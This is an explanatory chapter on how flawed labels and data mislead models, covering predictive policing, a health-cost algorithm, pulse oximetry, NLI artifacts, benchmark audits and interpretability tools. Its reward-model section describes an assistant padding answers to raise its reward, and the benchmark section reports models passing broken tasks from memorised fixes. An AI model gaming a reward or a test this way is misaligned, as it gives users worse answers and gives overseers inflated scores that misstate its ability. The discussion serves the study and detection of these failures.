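With bail, the past decisions came from people. If a model decides where the next labels come from, its errors can feed back into its own training data. Predictive policing software uses recorded crime to choose where to send patrols, and the patrols then record more crime there. One such program, PredPol, estimates the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

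$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is a base rate for the area and the $t_i$ are the times of past recorded incidents. Each incident raises the estimate by an amount set by $\theta$ and $\omega$, and the increase then fades.

Lum and Isaac (*To predict and serve?*, 2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users live, based on public-health surveys. Police records showed drug crime in a few places, while the surveys suggested that drug use was widespread (HRDAG, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*). The algorithm would have kept sending officers to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily. These neighbourhoods were disproportionately Black and Latino, according to The Markup (2021), which also notes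 that the study used no predictions from a working PredPol installation. The comparison assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, which may be less true of selling drugs than of using them.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their simplest model has one officer, two areas called North and South, and an urn with a red ball for each incident recorded in North and a black ball for each in South. Each day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

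When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in each area is random, so it doesn't show that the rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in North and 11% in South, all patrols eventually go to South. If patrols are equal at first, North supplies 10/21, or 47.6%, of the new incidents, which is the correct share. If the next patrols follow that split, North supplies only 45.2%, because the officer now also goes there less often, and the same difference in crime rates is counted again each round.

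The result describes the very long run. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, North will typically still have about 40% of the balls when there are 16,600 in total. A system that discards old incidents can drift faster. If each year's patrols follow only the previous year's finds, North's share falls from 50% to 28% in ten years.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the police patrol. The table gives North's long-run share of patrols, calculated from the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive.

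| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Crime rates 10% and 11% | Crime rates 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |

A moderate number of reports nearly removes the error when the areas have similar crime rates, but a substantial error remains when the rates are unequal, even if reports have half the weight. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. Drug offences often have no victim who would call the police, so they are probably closer to the top rows of the table. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the data fed to the system can stop the loop.

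### What a glass-box model can show about absent cases

An additive model can help a developer notice some kinds of selection. Lengerich and colleagues draw a tick on the horizontal axis of each plot for every ten patients, so a reader can see where a curve is based on little data. Error bars usually widen there too. An implausible protective effect, such as disease A lowering the risk of B, is another reason to ask how people entered the dataset.

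None of these signs is reliable. The false protection in the hospital example is based on 1,900 patients, so its error bars would be narrow. Each plot shows the density of only one input, so if a dataset has many young patients and many cancer patients but no young patients with cancer, neither plot would reveal the gap. Selection can also hide a danger. In the heart-attack example, the deadly trait would have a score close to zero, so a reviewer looking for strange curves would miss it.

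When inputs are recorded for cases without a label, as with rejected loan applications, a developer can train a second additive model to predict which cases received a label. Where the predicted probability of a label is near zero, the main model has to extrapolate. If there are no records of the absent people, the developer can compare the dataset's averages with a census or another outside source. Griffith and colleagues caution that matching averages don't rule out selection, because an unrecorded trait or a combination of traits may have determined who entered the dataset.

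The curves could not reveal the error in the bail example. The released and jailed defendants have identical files, so data support every part of every curve, and more cases from the same judge would only narrow the error bars around 15%.

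## Labels and instruments that measure something else

Some datasets have a label for every case, but the label records something other than what the user wants to know. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one they care about, such as medical spending in place of illness. Developers often choose proxies because the real target is expensive or impossible to record, while the proxy is already available, as the cost of every medical visit is in a billing system.

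### What a model learns from a proxy

Let $e$ be the amount by which the recorded label $Y'$ exceeds the quantity of interest $Y$. Then

$$Y' = Y + e,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y'\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x]+\mathbb{E}[e\mid x].$$

A model that minimises squared error approximates the left side of the second equation, so it learns the target and the average label error together. If the label error averages zero for every kind of patient, it cancels out given enough records. If it averages the same amount for everyone, every prediction is off by that amount but the ranking is right. If the average depends on the inputs, the ranking can be wrong.

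Suppose that each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly medical costs, and that people who live far from a clinic skip $1,800 worth of visits a year. A patient with four illnesses then costs $8,000 a year if they live near the clinic and $6,200 if they live far away. A model trained to predict cost would rank the distant patient the same as nearby patients who have 3.1 illnesses on average.

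An additive model with distance as an input would assign a score of −$1,800 to living far away, and a reader might notice that distance doesn't make people healthier. Without that input, the model could still learn most of the error from last year's costs, which are also low for people who skip visits. The curve for last year's costs would rise, as a reader would expect.

The test labels contain the error too. No analysis of the costs alone can reveal it, because for any function $d(x)$, the labels would be exactly the same if the target were $Y+d(x)$ and the error were $e-d(x)$. Separating the target from the error requires measuring the target in another way for at least some patients.

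### Health costs in place of health needs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had such a second measurement in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

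The team linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their later costs and their medical records.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

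The error in the label explains the difference. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses, so over a third of the $1,801 seems to reflect which illnesses people had. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, jobs and child care still keep some people from using care, and that distrust and discrimination also play a part.

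An ordinary check of the label would probably have missed this, because sicker people do cost more to treat on average. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

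| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected a group with 41% more of those conditions than the cost model did, so using it makes a programme meant for sick people more accurate as well as fairer. The paper describes the models' performance as notably similar, which understates this difference.

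A larger figure from the paper, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which nobody knows when the algorithm calculates the scores, so although it measures the disparity, it doesn't show what a model with a better label would achieve.

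Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Selection by predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training process.

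The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild and severe conditions equally, and it usually includes a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients get less care, the count may miss some of their illnesses, so the new label may still understate their needs.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A measuring instrument can introduce the same kind of error. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the device sends two wavelengths of light through the body and measures the change in absorption, which melanin in the skin can affect. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate value.

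*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples in hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. It defined hidden low oxygen as an oximeter reading of 92% to 96% when the arterial sample showed less than 88%. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), this happened in 12% of measurements in Black patients and 4% in White patients at the University of Michigan, and in 17% and 6% in data from several hospitals. The Michigan data had 10,789 pairs of readings, but only 276 of the 1,609 patients were Black (HealthDay, 2021).

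Other studies found errors in the same direction in other patients. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that oximeters read on average 3.5 points too high for White children and 4.3 points too high for Black children. Although the difference is under one point, hidden low oxygen occurred in 5.8% of readings from White children and 9.6% of readings from Black children, because a small shift moves many readings across a threshold. A study of American veterans, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found that readings from Black patients were also less precise, so subtracting a fixed correction would not make them as reliable as readings from White patients.

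The size of the error is less certain than its direction. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* argues that most of the recent studies, including Sjoding's, pool devices from several manufacturers. The hospital studies also use recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour. They include only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial sample, which is a case of the selective labels described earlier. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concludes that hidden low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients, but that there is not enough evidence for firm conclusions about unequal clinical harm.

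The effect of the oximeter's error on a model depends on whether the oximeter supplies an input or the label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 readings between 92% and 96%, of which 200 are from Black patients, and the Michigan rates apply. Hidden low oxygen then occurs in 24 of the 200 readings and 32 of the other 800. A model that uses the oximeter reading as an input and the arterial value as the label predicts a risk of 5.6% for every patient, less than half the true risk of 12% for Black patients. Adding skin colour or race to the inputs would let the model learn the two rates.

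If the label comes from the oximeter, all 56 cases are labelled normal. No extra input can correct this, and a test against the same labels would penalise a model that correctly flagged them.

### Sentences that people write to fit a label

Costs and oximeter readings are labels that measure an existing case imperfectly. In some language datasets, people instead receive the label first and write a text to match it. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset for this task, researchers gave crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

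*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' habits often revealed the label. To write a false sentence, many workers added a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write one that might be true, they often added a purpose or a detail. To write a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or shortened the caption. In 8.8% of the true sentences, every word also appeared in the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others.

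The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest clues that a sentence was true, and phrases stating a purpose became a clue that it was possibly true.

The team trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions. They divided each test set into easy pairs, which this classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested three neural networks that used both sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last three columns are for the best network, DIIN. MultiNLI is a similar dataset with more varied texts, and its second test set uses types of text that are absent from the training data.

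| Test set | Most common label | New sentence only | DIIN, all pairs | DIIN, easy pairs | DIIN, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI, same text types | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI, new text types | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

DIIN did worse on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, which suggests that it relied partly on the clues. But the clues in the hard pairs point to a wrong answer, so a network that used only the clues would do very badly on those pairs. DIIN's 72.7% on them shows that it had also learned to compare the sentences.

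Every label in this dataset can be correct, so checking the labels would not fix it. Deleting the easy pairs doesn't fully work either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to those.

Models newer than those of 2018 still learn these clues. In 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* again trained a model on the second sentences in SNLI alone. A logistic regression that used mainly single words and negation predicted with over 78% accuracy whether this model would be confident.

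*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that when language models write the sentences, classifiers can also guess a pair's label from one sentence. A classifier trained on one language model's sentences worked much better on those of other language models than on the crowd-written sentences in SNLI, so language models may share writing patterns. Replacing crowd workers with several language models might therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

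### Ratings that train an assistant

Developers of chat assistants also train on human judgements. A common method shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, and then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the chance that raters prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

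$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If raters respond to something other than quality, the reward model learns that too. Suppose their choices depend on $q+0.4L$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $L$ is its length in hundreds of words. An answer whose quality is 0.5 lower but which is 200 words longer then scores 0.3 higher, and raters choose it 57% of the time. With enough ratings, the reward model learns $r=q+0.4L$. It predicts held-out ratings as well as possible because those raters like length too.

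The cost algorithm only ranked existing patients, but an assistant trained on these scores can change its answers to raise its score. If each 100 words of padding raises the reward by 0.3 and lowers quality by 0.1, adding 500 words raises the reward by 1.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. The answers may also become longer than any the raters saw, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

The same calculation applies to other features that raters might like, such as bullet points or agreement with an opinion in the question. A rater who shares the opinion may mistake agreement for accuracy. Checking facts takes more effort than noticing whether an answer is friendly or neatly laid out, so hurried raters could be especially prone to such errors.

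A reward that rises with length doesn't prove that the ratings are flawed, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. To test whether raters prefer length itself, a developer can lengthen an answer without adding content and ask raters to compare the two versions. The developer must already suspect length to run this test. To find preferences that nobody suspected, developers can search the rating data with sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into separate features.

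### Wrong answers in the test set

Wrong labels in a test set can make a model look better or worse than it is. In 2026, several widely used benchmarks for language models turned out to have many wrong labels.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the description of a fault and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Passing those tests is a proxy for a working fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

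They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One description specified a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that made three repairs.

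The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because they were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, not far above the best published score of 80.9%.

Models still solve some of the flawed problems, partly because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced original fixes or details of problem descriptions.

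This combination can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A solves 376 of the 418 sound problems and none of the flawed ones, while model B solves 355 sound problems and passes 31 flawed ones from memory. B scores 77.2% and A scores 75.2%, although A is better at programming.

OpenAI has an interest in finding fault with tests that its models fail. But Epoch AI, an outside research group, supports its view of this benchmark, marking it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

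OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a similar audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). A review by software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%).

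Some of these tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. An audit that starts from a model's failures, as the SWE-bench Verified audit did, is likely to miss this fault.

The best models passed 80.3% of the Pro tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so by their count each of these models passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. The models may have guessed or remembered hidden requirements in the other tasks, or the engineers may have called some workable tasks broken.

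FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, had errors even though expert mathematicians had vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it published a new version on 12 June. This version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

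Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for every model but the ranking stayed similar. You would expect this if the errors mostly caused correct answers to count as wrong for every model. If this happened on 42% of problems, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score about 52% and 46%. The better model would still rank first, but both would look much weaker than they were, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 6.

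## Inspecting image and language models

Models are harder to inspect when their inputs are images or text. An additive model of chest X-rays would need a curve for every pixel, and each curve would mean little, because the same pixel shows a rib in one patient and lung in the next. Developers can instead train a model without the real evidence, map which parts of an image affected a prediction, edit the image, search the network's internal numbers for suspect information, or split those numbers into pieces that a person can name.

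### Training a model without the evidence

An evidence-free baseline is a model trained on the same labels but without the part of the input that should decide the answer. For chest X-rays, a metadata-only baseline is given the hospital, the machine and the date, while a background-only baseline is given the film with the lungs blacked out. If such a model scores well above guessing on held-out cases, the dataset contains a shortcut that other models could learn. The SNLI classifier that was not given the captions and the fake-news model that used only the topic field were both evidence-free baselines. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, the make of scanner could strongly predict which X-rays were labelled as hip fractures.

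A high score from a background-only model doesn't show that the main model uses the background as a shortcut. Suppose the main model, trained on whole films, has an AUC of 0.90 and the background-only model has 0.80. The main model could be using the lungs, the background or both. If another model trained on the lungs alone also reaches 0.90, the background isn't needed for that score, though the main model may still use it.

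A low score doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts either, because the shortcut may be in the part the developer removed. For example, blacking out the lungs also removes any trace of the scanner that appears only in lung tissue.

The remaining input can also reveal the withheld evidence. A black patch in the shape of the lungs, for example, still shows how large they are. Something similar may have happened in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, where Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Their predictions were no better when the model also received the user's question. Movva and colleagues suggest that the answers often reveal the question. For example, an answer about visiting Rome for under $1,000 repeats what the user asked for. Another possible explanation is that raters pay little attention to the question.

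### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by its estimated influence on a prediction. The simplest kind calculates

$$\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p}\right|,$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$. A large value means that a slight change in the pixel would change the score a lot. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers.

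A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not what the network recognised there. A bright patch over the heart could come from an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. A heat map also can't pinpoint a trace that covers the whole film, such as contrast. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) mention in *RoentMod* that some heat maps stay nearly the same after researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones. Such maps may show the edges in an image rather than anything the network learned.

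Reviewing the maps also takes a lot of work. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pictures of horses have a photographer's tag in the same corner. A reviewer who looks at ten random maps has a 46% chance of seeing one with the tag, and may dismiss it as an oddity. Clustering software can compare all 1,000 maps and group those with similar bright areas, so the 60 appear together. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used clustering and found that an image classifier relied on such a tag to recognise horses. Clustering works best when the cue appears in the same place each time, and a person still has to decide whether a cluster makes sense.

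*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a statistical test based on heat maps. It is meant for cues that people can't see, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. The developer trains two more models to compare with the suspect one. One predicts the same disease from data in which it is about equally common in both sexes, and the other predicts sex.

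OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks them by their average heat, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. This gives one ranking per model. If the suspect model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex model's more than the balanced model can explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation,

$$\rho=\frac{r_{DS}-r_{DB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}},$$

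where $D$ is the suspect disease model, $S$ the sex model, $B$ the balanced model, and $r$ the ordinary correlation between two rankings. If $r_{DS}$ is 0.7 and the other two correlations are 0.5, $\rho$ is 0.6. If $r_{DS}$ is only 0.25, $\rho$ is zero, because the balanced model accounts for all the similarity.

The team tested the method by planting a shortcut in the training data. Of 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,950 showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions, and fell towards zero as the team added more exceptions to the pattern. In photographs of faces, where the label was blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the partial correlation started between 0.85 and 0.97 and eventually became negative.

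OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Some of the divisions had 256 regions, but Grad-CAM's map for one of the networks, ResNet50, is a 7×7 grid enlarged to the size of the image. Neighbouring regions therefore tend to have similar heatmap values, and the p-values are probably too small. This matters little for a correlation of 0.9 but could matter for a weak one.

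A correlation also can't show that the model depends on the regions. Achara and colleagues tested this by weakening the regions linked to the sex model and strengthening those linked to the balanced one inside the network. The table gives the accuracy for whichever combination of label and sex the model classified worst.

| Network and images | Unchanged | Reweighted | Reweighted with a shuffled map |
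|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The map clearly showed something important in the faces, where gender shows in specific areas such as the lower face. It helped little with the X-rays, where signs of sex may be spread across the film and fluid doesn't always collect in the same spot.

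OSCAR also requires the developer to already suspect an attribute, have it recorded for every image, and have enough exceptions to train the balanced model. The images must be aligned so that a region shows the same part of the body in each.

### Editing the image

Changing only the suspected cue in an image tests more directly whether a model relies on it. Swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays was a simple version of this test. Recent image generators can make more complicated edits, such as adding signs of a disease.

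RoentMod, built by Cooke and colleagues, edits a real chest X-ray to match a written request, such as "right upper lobe mass". It combines two existing image generators without further training. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images made from 100 normal X-rays and found 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because they appeared in only 76% and 70%.

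Cooke and colleagues used the edited films to test four published models that each screen for many diseases at once. When they added one finding to a normal film, the predictions for other findings changed in all four models. For example, adding fluid in the lungs (oedema) changed the predicted chance of a hernia. Ark+'s predictions changed least, but adding a lung mass still raised them for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. A rise of 20 points would move a film from the middle of the ranking to the 70th percentile.

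The models seem to have learned that a patient with one problem often has others. This is true in hospitals, and a model that estimates overall risk could legitimately use it. But a radiologist who wants to know whether a film shows pneumonia needs a prediction based on signs of pneumonia.

Some of the reactions may have been correct. Films to which RoentMod added oedema also showed an enlarged heart 92% of the time, and films with other added findings did so 35% to 50% of the time. The team reported the median change in prediction, which partly guards against mistaking correct reactions for shortcuts. If fewer than half the films show an unrequested enlarged heart, a perfect model's median prediction for an enlarged heart should barely change. Most of the oedema films do show one, so a rise in its predicted chance in those films is not evidence of a shortcut.

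Models might also detect traces of the editing process that radiologists can't see. Running the same films through the editor without requesting a disease would help rule this out.

The team then trained a new model on real films from the NIH and edited ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real NIH films. PadChest is a Spanish dataset that was not used to train either model.

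| Finding | NIH, real films only | NIH, with edited films | PadChest, real films only | PadChest, with edited films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

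The new model also reacted much less to unrelated findings. However, weaker shortcuts may not explain all of the higher AUC, because one of the generators had learned from films taken at a Boston hospital, and the edited films therefore added information that the NIH data lacked. The gains in Spain were mostly small, and Ark+, which had trained on many more real films, reached an AUC of 0.877 there for pneumonia.

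Because each edited film had exactly one requested finding, the new model learned to underpredict a finding when another was present. Generating some films with several findings might fix this.

### Probing the embedding

A network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it makes a prediction. A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that predicts something else from the embedding, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's sex. The developer keeps the network fixed and trains only the probe. If the probe's predictions are accurate on held-out cases, the embedding contains that information.

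Even if a probe can predict sex from a network's embedding, the network may not use sex to predict disease. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $e_1$ for fluid around the lungs and $e_2$ for sex, and the disease score is $s=3e_1$. A probe can predict sex perfectly from $e_2$, but changing $e_2$ doesn't change $s$.

Achara and colleagues found this difference in real networks. For ResNet50 on chest X-rays, a probe for sex had an AUC of 0.924 in the network with the planted shortcut and 0.909 in the one trained on balanced data. The probe's AUC barely reflected how differently the two networks performed on patients who broke the pattern. With InceptionV3, the probe's AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758, so balancing the data sometimes reduces the encoded information.

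A developer can also erase the embedding direction that encodes the attribute. When Achara and colleagues tried this on the biased classifiers, performance didn't change, even though those classifiers relied on the shortcut. The network may store the same information in other directions too, so an erasure test that shows no effect is weak evidence that a model is sound.

A probe can also miss information. Cajas and colleagues therefore developed ShortKit-ML, a software package that includes more than 20 detection methods and counts how many flag a problem. They tested most of the methods on artificial embeddings, some of which contained no shortcut. Three methods flagged these clean embeddings every time. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms.

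The team then looked for signs of sex, age and race in the embeddings of chest X-rays from two datasets.

| Attribute and dataset | Methods that flagged it, out of 13 | Without the three that always raise an alarm, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, CheXpert | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| Race, CheXpert | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Race, MIMIC-CXR | 5 | 2 |

The probes give good evidence that the embeddings encode sex. On one network's embeddings of the MIMIC-CXR films, the probe's F1 was 0.99. The probes did not detect race, and Cajas and colleagues suggest that the embeddings encode it in a more complicated form that other methods can find.

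Their results support this only weakly. Five methods produced most of the flags on the X-rays. Three of them always raise an alarm, and a fourth raised one on clean embeddings of 512 numbers, the largest size tested. The same methods flagged age and race in every network, which is odd for two such different attributes. Achara and colleagues cite other work in which networks recognised race in several kinds of medical image, so the information may well be there, but the ShortKit-ML counts don't establish it.

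### Splitting activations into named features

A probe can only find what the developer thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders can help when nobody knows which shortcut to suspect.

As a language model reads a text, it represents each word or part of a word by a long list of numbers, called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list $x$ as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

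$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

$$\lVert\epsilon(x)\rVert+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

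If a classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, $s=w\cdot x+c$, its score splits into readable parts:

$$s=\sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot v_i)+w\cdot b+c+w\cdot\epsilon(x).$$

This breakdown resembles the table of terms for one pneumonia patient. Suppose a classifier reads a male nurse's biography. A feature for "he" and "his" contributes −3.0, one for patient care contributes +1.2, and everything else adds 0.1. The total is −1.7, so the classifier puts the chance that he is a nurse at 15%. Without the gender feature, the total is +1.3 and the chance is 79%. But unlike the inputs of an additive model, the features have to be interpreted, and the remainder $w\cdot\epsilon(x)$ can't be.

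In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this idea to remove a gender shortcut, with a method they called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy and selected the 67 most important. After reading examples of each, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set those to zero.

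The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

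SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without using any balanced labels. The biographies alone couldn't show whether gender or profession was the right basis for the prediction, so a person had to supply that knowledge. The method also needed separate features for gender and profession, which Pythia-70M could learn from its large body of general training text, where the two don't always go together. The team couldn't use single neurons instead of features because they could interpret almost none of them.

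The test may have been too easy. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies works about as well as SHIFT. A classifier trained on the edited texts reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group when it read an earlier layer of the language model, but 86.5% overall when it read the original layer. The post also shows that removing 10 features, all tied to individual words, accounts for most of SHIFT's improvement before further training. It doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, but calls for tests where deleting a few words can't remove the shortcut.

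Researchers still use the design to compare autoencoders. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that removes features linked to an unwanted attribute, such as gender, and then measures accuracy on balanced data. *AudioSAE* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which removing gender shortcuts again improved a classifier of biographies. But it also cites work from that year in which autoencoder features were no better than simple probes at several classification tasks. If you already know which attribute to look for, a probe will probably take less work.

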